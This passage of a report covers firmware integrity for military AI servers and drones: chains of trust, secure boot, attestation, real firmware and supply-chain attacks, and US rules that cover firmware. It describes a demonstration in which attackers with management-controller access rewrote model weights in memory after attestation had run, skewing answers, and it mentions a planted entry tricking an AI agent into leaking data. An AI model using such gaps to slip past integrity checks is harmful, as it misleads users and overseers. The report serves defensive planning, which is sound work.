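# Secure boot, hardware attestation and firmware control for military AI systems

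## The firmware beneath a military AI system, and how its integrity can be checked

Firmware is code stored in a hardware component that starts and controls that component, below the operating system. It sits in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off, and almost all electronic devices contain some, according to *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A model that sorts drone imagery for an army runs on an operating system, which depends on processors, network cards and drives, and the firmware in each of these starts running before the operating system does. Anyone who can replace that firmware can read or alter the data passing through the component, or stop the machine. Security software that runs above the firmware will often miss the compromise. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026),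 from Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security, describes a demonstration with the chip maker NVIDIA in which such a compromise could affect a model's reasoning. Altered model weights are one possible result, as Geller reported in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026).

### What carries firmware in one AI server

A current example is NVIDIA's DGX B300, a server built around eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the accelerators that do most of the arithmetic in an AI model. NVIDIA's August 2026 *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists 21 separately versioned pieces of firmware for it. The table groups them by the job they do.

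| Part | What its firmware does | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up code (UEFI) | Prepares the processor and memory, then hands over to the operating system | NVIDIA releases it |
| Management controller (BMC) | Powers, monitors and reflashes the server remotely | NVIDIA releases it |
| GPUs | Starts and controls each accelerator | NVIDIA |
| NVSwitch chips | Carries data between GPUs | NVIDIA |
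| GPU-tray controller and its logic chip | Monitors and manages the GPU tray | NVIDIA releases both |
| Network cards (three entries) | Moves data in and out of the server | NVIDIA, Intel |
| PCIe switches | Connects processors, cards and drives | Broadcom |
| Drives (two entries) | Stores and returns data | Micron, SK hynix |
| Power supplies | Regulates power | Delta |
| Small logic chips, or CPLDs (four entries) | Runs basic board functions | NVIDIA releases them |
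| External roots of trust (three entries) | Checks other firmware before it runs | NVIDIA |
| Trusted Platform Module (TPM) | Stores keys and start-up records | Maker not listed |

UEFI (Unified Extensible Firmware Interface) replaced the older BIOS standard. Most readers will have seen its screen before Windows or Linux starts. The management controller is less familiar but more useful to an intruder. It is a small, separate computer on the server board that keeps working while the server is off. The US National Security Agency and the civilian cyber agency CISA warned that an intruder could use it to switch off the TPM and Secure Boot, two defences meant to catch tampering (NSA, 2023). Their guide, quoted in iTnews' *CISA, NSA urge companies to harden up their BMC firmware*, adds that the controller's firmware starts as soon as power reaches the server and "has access to all resources"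 of the machine.

The single line for GPU firmware understates what is inside the chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes three small processors inside the H100, an earlier NVIDIA GPU: one that checks code early in start-up, one that manages the GPU, and one that handles security functions. Some of the code they run is stored off the GPU. NVIDIA's driver, which is ordinary software on the host, sends this code to the GPU during start-up, and the first processor checks NVIDIA's signature before launching it. A new driver can therefore bring new GPU firmware, and a programme that records only the versions in the firmware package will miss the change. Gu and colleagues inferred much of this from driver traffic and patents, because the code on the GPU is closed.

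So 21 is a minimum. Even some fans have a programmable microcontroller, and a computer platform may hold tens or even hundreds of them, according to Regenscheid (2017) in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, the draft of a guideline that NIST finalised in May 2018.

The computer in a drone or ground vehicle is smaller, and less has been published about it. Typically, one circuit board carries a combined processor and accelerator chip, flash storage, a radio and sensor controllers. *Secure embedded firmware for defence systems*, an article by the design consultancy Ignitec, lists the usual contents of the firmware image: a small real-time operating system, communications and cryptographic code, and precompiled files from the makers of radios, sensors and power chips. Some of those files come with little information about who built them or how. These boards usually have no management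 controller, so they receive new firmware by cable from a maintenance laptop or over a radio link.

### Who writes it, who signs it and who can change it

*Securing UEFI* (Sarvepalli, 2023) traces how start-up code usually reaches a computer. Specialist BIOS vendors inherit code from the processor maker and from open-source projects, then pass their version to the factory that builds the board. The factory may modify it again before it reaches the final brand, such as Dell or Lenovo, which has typically contributed less than 10 per cent of the code. A typical laptop or desktop carries about 50 modules for the earliest stage of start-up and 180 for the next. All are equally privileged and none are isolated from one another, so one bad module can compromise the rest.

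The other parts come from additional companies. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*, for the B300's sister model, lists eight outside suppliers: Astera Labs, Broadcom, Delta, Intel, Kioxia, LiteOn, Micron and Samsung. It lists both a Samsung and a Micron model for the same type of drive, so two servers with the same model number can hold different firmware.

Buyers often know little about the firmware in their own machines. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Plexal and Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, 2026) places embedded firmware in the bottom layer of that chain. In the workshop behind the paper, 78 per cent of participants said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, but the survey covered only 18 people from 13 organisations, so the figure is weak evidence.

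Fewer companies sign firmware than write it. A device should accept firmware only from an authorised source, which Regenscheid says is typically the maker of the whole system or of the individual part. For the GPU, that is NVIDIA. UEFI also keeps a set of keys that control what it loads next, and in July 2026 NVIDIA updated the B200's set to include a newer Microsoft key, signed with NVIDIA's own top-level key. The holder of such a Microsoft key can change the lists of boot software that the server accepts or refuses. As shipped, the server is therefore under the control of two American companies in this respect, and the armed force that bought it shares that control only if it installs its own keys.

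Permission to start an update is separate, and far more people may have it. NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* lists the requirements for the DGX H100 and H200: a package from the company's support portal, an update tool, and the management controller's network address, user name and password. The sample commands use "admin" for both the user name and the password. An operator can also run the update from the server's own operating system. The management controller will update the start-up code, the external roots of trust, the PCIe switches, the power supplies and the logic chips in one run from a single bundle, according to NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps*. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* notes that the controller can also push updates while the server is powered off.

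A thief with a stolen password can choose when to install signed firmware, but he cannot install his own code if the signature checks work. He may also be able to install an older, vulnerable version that is still validly signed, unless the device has rollback protection to block it.

### Hashes, signatures and the chain of trust

All these checks begin with a hash, a short number of fixed length that a program computes from a file of any size. If a maker's entire firmware were the word "hello", the common hash function SHA-256 would turn it into a string of 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba. Changing the word to "Hello" would produce a string beginning 185f8db3. Nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, so comparing two hashes is as good as comparing the files.

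A hash can reveal that a file has changed, but not who made it. To let a device check the source, the maker uses a pair of keys. The maker computes a digital signature over the hash with the secret key, called the signing key, and ships the signature with the firmware. The device holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but not produce them. When the device receives a file, it computes the hash itself and checks the signature against it. If the maker signed "hello", that file passes, but "Hello" fails with the same signature because its hash is different. To get "Hello" to run, an attacker has to steal the signing key, replace the public key in the device, or find a flaw in the checking code.

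The public key and the first piece of checking code must therefore be stored where an attacker cannot rewrite them, such as in read-only memory or one-time fuses inside a chip. This is the root of trust, the small piece of hardware and fixed code that everyone assumes is correct and from which every later check starts. Under Regenscheid's definition, nothing can detect a root of trust misbehaving, and he leaves responsibility for its soundness with the vendor.

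The root checks "hello", "hello" checks the program that loads the operating system, and that program checks the operating system. Engineers call this sequence a chain of trust. Each link checks only the next piece of code, and only when that code loads. If a bug in "hello" lets an attacker skip its check, the attacker can tamper with everything that loads afterward, even though the signature on "hello" is genuine.

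A server has several chains of trust. A drive's controller may need one independent of the main processor's, because a different company made the controller and it runs separate code. A buyer who hears that a server "has a root of trust" should ask which of the 21 entries that root covers.

### Secure boot, measured boot and attestation

Secure boot is a start-up process in which each stage checks the signature of the next and refuses to run code that fails. According to Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow’s Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency*, the hardware root of trust usually checks the UEFI image first, and the checks then proceed one component at a time to the operating system's loader and kernel.

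Measured boot need not stop anything. Before a stage runs, the stage before it computes its hash and adds that to a record in protected storage, usually in the TPM. Software cannot write to this record freely. It can only extend it, by the rule

new record = H(old record ‖ hash of the next stage)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The same stages in the same order always produce the same final value, and a changed, missing or reordered stage produces another. Malware that gains control late in the process cannot wind the record back to hide what ran earlier.

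In attestation, a device sends another party a signed report of what hardware it is and what firmware it is running. The other party, called the verifier, is a service that compares the report with reference values (known-good hashes or versions) and decides whether the device meets policy. The device has to sign with a key that an impostor cannot copy. Gu and colleagues describe how the manufacturer of the H100 burns a unique identity key into each chip's fuses, and how the chip signs its reports with a second key derived from the identities embedded in the silicon.

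Suppliers and buyers confuse secure boot with attestation, and the resulting mistakes are serious. A machine with secure boot but no attestation may be sound, but its owner has only the machine's own unverified reports as evidence. Attestation alone doesn't prevent a machine from running an attacker's code, although the machine can send an accurate, properly signed report that it is doing so.

BlackLotus, a family of malware for Windows computers, shows why a programme needs secure boot, measured boot and attestation together. According to Sarvepalli, the malware first installs a genuine, validly signed boot loader with a known flaw, then uses the flaw to break the chain of trust. Secure boot alone accepts the loader because its signature is valid. Measured boot alone records the loader's hash inside the machine, where nobody checks it. Attestation sends the hash to a verifier, but the report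 still passes if the reference values include the flawed loader. Even a failed report changes nothing until someone acts on it, for instance by withholding the keys that unlock the model.

The remedy is to block the old version everywhere. UEFI does this with a list of forbidden signatures and hashes, which secure boot checks before it runs anything. Sarvepalli is not optimistic about this method, because storage for the list is small and the software that updates it does not confirm that the block took effect. Blocking a widely used loader can also stop many working computers from starting, so the industry body that maintains the list is slow to add entries. A verifier with current reference values is therefore needed to find machines that never received the new list.

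### What is particular to defence

All of this technology is commercial, and NVIDIA sells the same servers to banks. But the different conditions of military use weaken assumptions behind the commercial designs.

Armed forces keep equipment for decades, while vendors support commercial computer parts for several years. Firmware changes in the meantime, and NVIDIA's change list for the B300 already includes six versions of the management controller's firmware. Sarvepalli thinks that even on ordinary networks, the average time to patch firmware is probably much longer than the 150 days that earlier research found for other software. Patching will take longer still for a weapon system that needs new trials after each change, and the vendor will eventually stop issuing fixes.

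Many military networks also have no connection to the internet, so someone has to download each package from the vendor's portal and carry it across. The same goes for the lists of forbidden signatures and the reference values. The verifier has to run inside the closed network, and recovery after a failed update has to work there too. Regenscheid recommends that devices support both local repair and repair over a network, but a ship at sea may have only local repair.

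Military devices can be captured, which gives an adversary physical access to their firmware. Some devices let a person who is physically present load firmware without the normal signature check, as a way to rescue a broken machine. Regenscheid warns that this exposes the device to anyone who can get their hands on it. That risk is tolerable in a locked data centre but not in a drone that may come down behind enemy lines. Chip makers also limit which physical attacks they defend against. According to Gu and colleagues, the threat model for the H100's confidential-computing protections excludes opening the chip package to probe the connections inside, because such work is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That reasoning is weaker against an intelligence service with a dozen captured units, which can destroy eleven while trying to get into one.

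States can also target suppliers, by infiltrating them or compelling them by law. The 2023 leak of keys belonging to the hardware maker Micro-Star International showed that a vendor's signing keys can be exposed. If a government obtains such a key, firmware it signs will pass every signature check in the chain. The programme could still detect the substitution by comparing firmware measurements with reference values it recorded itself from tested firmware, provided the measurements come from hardware that the attacker does not control.

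### Firmware as a controlled dependency

A controlled dependency is a part that others supply but that a programme keeps at an approved version and changes only by its own recorded decision. To control firmware this way, the programme needs an approved baseline, which is the recorded set of firmware versions and settings it has tested and authorised for a system. When a vendor issues a new release, fielded machines stay as they are until an authorised person approves the release for the baseline.

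The usual alternative is an update that installs itself when the vendor releases it, as on most phones, so the vendor decides and the owner finds out afterwards. Regenscheid distinguishes between authentic and authorised updates. An update is authentic if it came from the maker and nobody has altered it. It is authorised if whoever has the right to decide, typically the owner, has given permission to install it. Under automatic installation, an authentic update counts as authorised. According to a reply on organisational control in a question-and-answer exchange in Firmware Security's *NIST SP 800-193*, makers were the natural choice to sign updates, but some organisations would also want to authorise them for their own equipment. For those cases NIST had discussed countersigning, in which the owner adds its own signature to the releases it approves.

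NVIDIA's release notes for the B300 show why an owner might want that second signature. One update turned off a power-saving state on the links between GPUs by default, with a negligible effect on running models and a small effect on training them. Others changed fan behaviour and temperature thresholds, which matters if the server is installed in a hot, cramped vehicle shelter. After any downgrade of the management controller's firmware, an administrator also has to clear one of its databases because the formats are incompatible.

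There are also good reasons to update quickly. According to MeriTalk's report on NIST's 2025 revision of its security controls, the agency says that a patch narrows the window for attackers but can have unintended consequences. Hannan-Jones (2026), a British security consultant, argues in the opinion piece *Trust in code* that autonomy in UK defence depends on continuous updates. The B300 notes include a fix for a fault that could hang the GPU driver after roughly 60 days of continuous running. A programme that froze its firmware before that fix would have a command-post server liable to fail in its third month of operation. The record should therefore show who decided to keep an old version and which known faults they accepted.

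## What firmware compromise has done, and what has only been demonstrated

Holding firmware at an approved version takes test time and delays fixes, so a programme needs to know how much danger this avoids. Attackers have used some methods of compromising firmware against real victims. Researchers have shown others only in a laboratory, and a few more are inferred from how the hardware works. Companies that sell firmware security often cite all three kinds together, which makes the danger look better documented than it is.

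### Attacks on real machines

In 2018 the security company ESET found malicious code, which it named LoJax, in the start-up firmware of a victim's computer. The attackers, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, were targeting government bodies in the Balkans and in central and eastern Europe. Neither reinstalling the operating system nor replacing the disk removed LoJax. But it had no valid signature, so a machine with secure boot switched on and properly set up would not have run it.

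In December 2021 the Iranian company Amnpardaz described malware that infected the management controllers of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) servers and repeatedly wiped the servers' disks. It also blocked firmware updates while showing administrators a success message and the version number they expected. The version number a controller reports is therefore poor evidence of what firmware it is running.

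On 25 June 2025 CISA added the first management controller flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, was in MegaRAC, controller software that AMI supplies to many server brands. It let a remote attacker skip the login and do anything an administrator can, and it had the maximum severity score of 10. The affected products included HPE's Cray XD670, an AI training server with eight NVIDIA GPUs. AMI had issued a fix in March, and CISA gave civilian federal agencies three weeks to install it.

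CISA named no victims and did not describe the attacks. The listing is good evidence that someone exploited the flaw, but it doesn't show that anyone used it to install persistent malicious firmware, or that any victim was running AI.

The closest case to a wartime firmware attack is the attack on the satellite company Viasat on 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to *An Achilles Heel of Today's Armed Forces* (Paulus, 2025), a study for the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, Russian military intelligence hijacked a software update from the company to cut the Ukrainian military's connections. Viasat said instead that intruders entered its management network through a badly configured remote-access system and sent legitimate management commands that overwrote data in the modems' flash memory. Tens of thousands of modems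 dropped off the network.

If Viasat's account is right, the intruders did not need forged firmware, so a signature check on firmware images would not have stopped them. The modems carried out the commands because they came from the authorized management system. A drone fleet with one central maintenance server has the same weakness.

### Malicious and faulty updates from the vendor

A signature check also fails if an attacker alters the code before the vendor signs it. This happened at SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion product monitors networks. Russian spies got into its build system and added their code to Orion, and SolarWinds then signed and shipped the altered software. Up to 18,000 customers installed it. The spies followed up on far fewer, including the agency that maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile. That agency had strict security, as Paulus points out, and the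 spies did not try to break into it directly.

The attack on ASUS, a Taiwanese computer maker, was closer to firmware because it used Live Update, the tool ASUS installs on its computers to deliver start-up firmware, drivers and applications. For several months in 2018, attackers distributed an altered copy of the tool from ASUS's servers with a genuine ASUS signature. The security company Kaspersky, which named the operation ShadowHammer, found the altered tool on more than 57,000 of its customers' machines and estimated the total at over a million. The attackers were targeting only about 600 machines, whose network-card addresses they had written into the code. On every other computer, the added code did almost nothing.

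Orion and Live Update are not firmware, but a firmware vendor's build system can be compromised in the same way, and most of the checks described so far would then fail together. Secure boot would accept the compromised release, and attestation would also pass if the programme recorded its reference values from that release.

Testing updates before approval offers limited protection. The SolarWinds code stayed idle for up to two weeks before it contacted its operators, so a ten-day trial could have found nothing. Delaying installation would have helped only if the delay lasted months, because the altered updates went out in spring 2020 and the public learned of them in December. A test bench would have missed ShadowHammer unless it included one of the 600 targeted machines. Cutting outside connections would have been more useful against SolarWinds, because the spies had to send instructions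 to their code, but it would do little against code built to destroy a machine on a set date.

An update can also do great damage without an attacker. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that, according to Paulus, made about 8.5 million devices temporarily unusable. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not start up to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

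Some CrowdStrike customers had chosen to stay a version or two behind the newest release, but this didn't protect them, because their setting held back only new versions of the program and the faulty file was a data update that went to everyone. The equivalent mistake with an AI server would be to freeze the firmware package but not the GPU driver, which includes firmware. An approved baseline has to cover everything the vendor can change. A faulty firmware update could also be harder to repair than the CrowdStrike failure was, because a board with damaged start-up code may not reach a recovery screen.

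### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

None of these field cases involved changing an AI model's answers to its user. The best evidence that firmware access could do so is *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, which Eclypsium published on 29 October 2026 after working with NVIDIA. Eclypsium sells firmware security products, including continuous checks of GPUs, servers and management controllers in AI data centres (Eclypsium, *AI infrastructure*). It had also announced in December 2025 that NVIDIA had accepted it into its programme for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025).

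The researchers attacked a computing platform made by NVIDIA. Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, a Turkish summary of CNN's coverage, writes that the attacker must already control either the management controller or the data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors. Certain security settings must also be off. The attacker can then use the DPU to read and change code and data in the server's memory.

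The researchers used that access to alter the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. The altered model gave a much higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the second scenario, a model told a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once (何, 2026, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*). The attack takes less than a minute, and users notice nothing. Lyngaas (2026), in the account that CNN published first, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, identifies the weak point as the hardware, not the AI company's conduct.

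Eclypsium says the compromise is not visible to traditional security controls. The main reason is timing. According to a passage quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), a privileged component can alter weights and instructions in memory after the usual checks have finished. Eclypsium calls this an "integrity gap".

Suppose a server passes attestation at 06:02 and loads its model at 06:03. If someone changes the weights in memory at 06:30, the file on disk still has the right hash, and the 06:02 report is still genuine. NVIDIA describes attestation in its own confidential-computing service as "typically a one-time startup event". Repeating attestation later would detect altered firmware if the report covered the compromised part, but it would not detect the changed weights, because firmware measurements do not include them.

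A programme could hash the weights again while the model runs, but an attacker who can change code in the server's memory could also change the hashing program. It would be better to run the check from a separate machine, which could send the model a fixed set of questions each day and compare the answers with recorded ones. This would catch crude damage but would probably miss a change confined to one subject, such as Taiwan, unless a question touched on it.

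According to 何, NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory access protections effectively block this route. Eclypsium holds, in Kalaycı's summary, that such controls work only as well as their owners configure and use them. The two positions are compatible, because the demonstration required some protections to be off. The practical question for a buyer is whether those protections are on when the machine arrives and stay on after the next update.

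NVIDIA also offers a stricter mode, Protected PCIe, for its eight-GPU H100 and H200 systems. It places the eight GPUs and the four switches between them inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor shields from the rest of the server. Attestation covers the GPUs and the switches. The mode requires NVIDIA firmware 1.7.0 or later and an AMD or Intel processor that supports this shielding. It leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted to gain speed. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how someone with physical access may still get past the processor's shielding.

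Two independent hardware security experts reviewed the demonstration for CNN and found it credible, and Eclypsium briefed the NSA and CISA. That is more scrutiny than most vendor research gets, although a review is weaker evidence than a replication. NVIDIA's participation adds credibility because a chip maker gains little from exaggerating an attack on its own platform, though NVIDIA was announcing a new security product at about the same time. The demonstration shows that someone with this access can steer a model's answers, but not how often anyone gets the access. The 2025 CISA listing is partial evidence on that question, since it confirms that attackers do target management controllers.

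### Server firmware checks and GPU memory

Other laboratory work has tested the defences. In January 2025 the server maker Supermicro fixed a flaw that NVIDIA researchers had found in its management controller. The flaw, CVE-2024-10237, let an altered firmware image pass the controller's signature check. In September the firmware security company Binarly reported that the fix was incomplete (CVE-2025-7937) and that a related flaw, CVE-2025-6198, also let an attacker bypass the controller's root of trust. In both cases the controller relied on information inside the image to decide which parts of it to check. An attacker first needed administrator access to the controller, but could then install code that would survive reinstalling the operating system.

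So a supplier can truthfully say that its controller checks signatures, even though the check can fail. The January fix is more worrying, because a programme that had tested the new release, approved it and closed the issue would have remained exposed for eight months without knowing.

TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws*, from August 2026, describes further flaws that could give an attacker hardware-level control. A month later, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) announced critical flaws in OpenBMC, an open-source alternative to products such as MegaRAC. They allowed an attacker to bypass the login or gain greater privileges through a long-standing remote management protocol. Its author works for runZero, which sells tools for finding exposed devices. A programme that uses open-source controller firmware can inspect the code but still needs to patch it.

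*AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) recounts how researchers at the University of Toronto found a different weakness, in the GPU's memory. By changing a single bit, they cut a model's accuracy from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent. One bit can have this effect because many models store each weight as a 16-bit number in which five bits set the scale. Flipping the highest of those five bits turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, which then dominates everything the model computes from it.

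The Toronto team produced these faults on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card, by running a program on the same GPU that repeatedly accessed nearby memory cells. Osborne's claim that no prompt filter or software patch can fix this flaw is true but a little misleading, because the owner of an A6000 can switch on error correction, which repairs single flipped bits. NVIDIA recommended doing so. The researchers found that it slowed the card by up to 10 per cent and took up about 6 per cent of its memory. Newer chips such as the H100 have error correction built into the memory itself, which should hide faults of this kind.

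Firmware control would not stop this attack, because the attacker doesn't replace any firmware, but the approved baseline should include the error correction setting. The attack matters most where different users share a GPU. A drone's computer running a single approved program is much less exposed.

### Risks that rest on inference

Some of the most alarming claims about AI hardware are untested inferences about what an attacker could do. Eclypsium's *Securing supply chains for GenAI models and hardware* discusses a flaw in the management controllers of NVIDIA's DGX servers that let an attacker run code without logging in. NVIDIA reported the flaw and rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. Eclypsium infers that an attacker could use it to plant a lasting backdoor, then control the models on the server, their training data and their results. Each step is plausible, and the 2026 demonstration makes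 the last one more so.

The same applies to AI systems that write software. Geller quotes Eclypsium's suggestion that a subtle change to a running model could bias it towards weaker certificate checks or unsafe components. A military software team using such a model would then build the weakness into other systems, where an inspection of the original server would not find it. The demonstrations that Eclypsium publicised did not show this. They concerned a forecast and a piece of medical advice.

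An adversary could also tamper with hardware or firmware before the buyer receives it. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attack methods for the US government, lists this method, and its *Supply Chain Compromise* (2020) recommends boot integrity checks, physical inspection and comparison with a known-good baseline. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked, published in 2014, showed the NSA intercepting network equipment in transit to install implants. The method has therefore been used on ordinary hardware, but extending that finding to AI accelerators is still an inference.

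Tampering with the chip's design would be even harder to find. NYU's *Caution* (2026) summarises a study led by Jason Blocklove in which AI systems such as ChatGPT helped create hidden flaws that could leak data or give an attacker remote access. Secure boot offers little protection against such flaws, because a flawed chip could still run genuine firmware.

### The case that attackers have easier routes

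A sceptic could accept everything above and still object to spending much on firmware security, because most attackers don't need to compromise firmware. Even in the Eclypsium work, Geller notes that the easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. Days earlier, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) had described in *Hands Off* a malicious module written in Python, the programming language that most AI software uses. It changed a model's answers by rewriting weights in GPU memory, without changing the firmware. Their company, Stealthium, sells a detector for such changes, but their finding still weakens firmware vendors' case, because an attacker can get much the same result with ordinary malware.

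Other software is often open to attack too. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) reported that hundreds of GPU servers were exposed to a flaw in NVIDIA's monitoring software. *AI infrastructure*, by the security company Red Canary, warns that AI tools are adding to the credentials that attackers look for, and that one malicious entry on a code-sharing site could trick an AI agent into leaking private data.

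Attackers can also get in through people and service providers, and an insider at a vendor could be more useful to an intelligence service than any flaw in a server. Individuals associated with Chinese intelligence reached the systems of the largest US military shipbuilder through its cloud provider between 2013 and 2018, according to Paulus. In November 2026, spying allegations involving NVIDIA raised the question of how well chip companies guard against foreign agents. *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that military investigators say they help the companies, while some executives call the assistance one-sided.

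The sceptic is right about what to fix first on an ordinary connected server. A programme that leaves the default password on its management controllers should change it before buying a firmware scanner. The small number of public cases is weaker evidence for the sceptic's position. Security software rarely looks below the operating system, and armed forces seldom publish their own compromises, so a low count would be likely whether attacks were rare or fairly common.

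Firmware deserves special control in a military system because malware in it can persist and because firmware updates reach even closed networks. A force that suspects ordinary malware can wipe the disks and reinstall, but LoJax would have survived that. On a network with no internet connection, the easy remote routes mostly disappear, but firmware packages still come in from the vendor on approved media. Captured equipment and long service lives add to the exposure. Firmware therefore deserves more of the security budget for a command-post server or a drone than it would in an office. I would not put it ahead of passwords, network separation and control of the host's software in either setting, and several of those measures also protect the firmware.

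The table sets each threat against its strongest evidence and the control that addresses it.

| Threat | Strongest evidence | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned code in start-up firmware | Field: LoJax | Secure boot, starting from a root of trust that covers the start-up code |
| Old signed version with a known flaw | Field: BlackLotus | Rollback protection, and a verifier with current reference values |
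| Takeover of the management controller | Field: the MegaRAC flaw listed in June 2025 | Separate management network, unique passwords, prompt approval of fixes |
| Controller that reports a false version | Field: the HPE server malware | Attestation signed by hardware the controller cannot alter |
| Misuse of the central management system | Field: Viasat | Tight limits on who can send commands, and a second person's approval for fleet-wide changes |
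| Malicious update signed by the vendor | Field: SolarWinds and ShadowHammer | Approval of each release, staged installation, no outside connections; some risk remains |
| Faulty update with no attacker | Field: CrowdStrike | Staged installation, and a recovery method tested without a network |
| Stolen or leaked vendor signing key | Leak: Micro-Star keys, 2023 | Reference values recorded from tested firmware, and a second signature by the owner |
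| Altered image that passes a flawed check | Laboratory: Supermicro controllers | Independent testing of the check, and a separate root of trust |
| Change to a model's weights in memory | Laboratory: Eclypsium; Stojaczyk and Tinoco | Memory access protections switched on, and repeated checks from another machine |
| Flipped bits in GPU memory | Laboratory: University of Toronto, in Osborne | Error correction switched on and recorded in the baseline |
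| Tampering before delivery | Field for network equipment; inference for AI accelerators | Platform certificate, inspection and comparison with a known-good baseline |
| Hidden flaw in the chip's design | Laboratory study in NYU; inference for fielded chips | Choice of supplier and independent chip testing; firmware controls do not address it |

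## Finding which laws and policies already require these controls

Few of the controls in that table are compulsory. None of the public American, British, EU or NATO rules described here requires an armed force to check all the firmware in an AI server with secure boot and attestation. However, programmes must already follow several general rules on government computers that cover firmware. The newer laws on military AI mostly list risks, such as tampering, and leave officials to write the requirements.

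Which rules apply depends on whether the system is a national security system, who hosts it and which clauses the contract contains. The buyer can then look up what each rule requires for firmware, start-up checks and attestation, and whether it is in force. If a presidential order calls for a policy within 90 days, that policy does not apply until it is issued. Guidance binds a supplier only if the contract includes it.

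### National security systems and their hosts

American law sets stricter rules for national security systems. These are government systems that serve intelligence or codebreaking, command forces, form an integral part of a weapon, or are critical to a military or intelligence mission. Systems that permanently hold classified information also count. Routine payroll, finance, logistics and personnel systems do not, according to the definition in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a July 2026 revision of the defence contract rules. (The Defense Department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.)

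Software that picks out targets for an armed drone is part of a weapon, and a brigade's command-post server is used to command forces, so both are national security systems. A model that forecasts demand for spare parts is probably routine logistics, unless the army runs it on a classified network. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), dated 12 June, requires each agency to keep an inventory of its national security systems and update it yearly, so a reviewer can ask whether a system is on the list.

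A system stays in this class when it moves to a contractor's premises, because the definition includes systems that a contractor operates on an agency's behalf. But hosting determines who can choose the firmware. If an army owns the server, the authorising official, who decides whether a system may operate, can withhold permission until the firmware meets the programme's requirements. The army has only its contractual rights over a server that the contractor owns. A commercial cloud provider chooses firmware for thousands of customers at once and is unlikely to hold back an update for one of them.

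### General rules that already cover firmware

The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) sets baseline security rules for these systems. NSPM-12 re-established it with four members, who represent the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the White House budget office and the NSA. Agencies must comply with its directives, and NIST's standards apply as a minimum unless the committee provides otherwise. The NSA's director can also issue emergency directives. Such a directive could order a firmware fix at short notice, so an approved baseline needs a fast process for urgent changes.

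NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, includes SI-7, which requires tools that detect unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information. SI-7 is part of NIST's standard sets of controls for moderate- and high-impact systems. But the organisation applying SI-7 chooses which software and firmware to check, so a programme could list the operating system's files, leave out the management controller and still comply.

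The same catalogue has optional controls that come much closer to what a military buyer needs:

- SI-7(9) verifies the start-up process.
- SI-7(10) protects start-up firmware.
- CM-14 blocks firmware that lacks an approved signature.
- IA-3(4) covers attestation of devices.

NIST includes none of the four optional controls in its standard sets. The CNSS publishes its own sets for national security systems in Instruction 1253, so a programme should check the current edition. If they are missing there too, the programme can add them to its own security plan, and the authorising official can then insist on them.

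NIST wrote its 2018 guideline on firmware resiliency as a set of recommendations, so the argument that NSPM-12 now makes it compulsory too is a weak basis for a contract. That argument is possible because NSPM-12 does not define "standards".

Another, older Defense Department rule, Instruction 8500.01 from 2014, requires new servers, laptops and similar devices to include a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) where the department's configuration guides call for one and the technology is available. A programme that buys a machine without a TPM when one is available must justify this in writing to the authorising official. The instruction's minimum version, TPM 1.2, is obsolete. More importantly, a server can comply even if nobody ever reads the start-up records in its TPM, and those records usually omit the firmware in GPUs, drives and power supplies.

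The department's configuration guides are stricter in places. Those for recent versions of Windows Server require Secure Boot to be on, but most AI servers run Linux, so a programme has to check the guide for its own operating system.

The department issued Instruction 5200.44, on trusted systems and networks, in 2012 and has since revised it. The instruction requires programmes to identify the components a mission depends on, manage supply chain risks to them, and control the quality, configuration and security of firmware throughout its life. It is probably the best existing authority for treating firmware as a controlled dependency, although the department leaves the method to each programme.

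NSPM-12 confirms CNSS Policy 15 as the standard for commercial cryptography in national security systems. Under that policy, the NSA expects new purchases to support quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, with some exceptions. The NSA gave firmware signing priority because a root of trust is hard to change after delivery. The policy determines which algorithm a signature uses but does not require a device to check the signature.

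### What defence contracts require of suppliers

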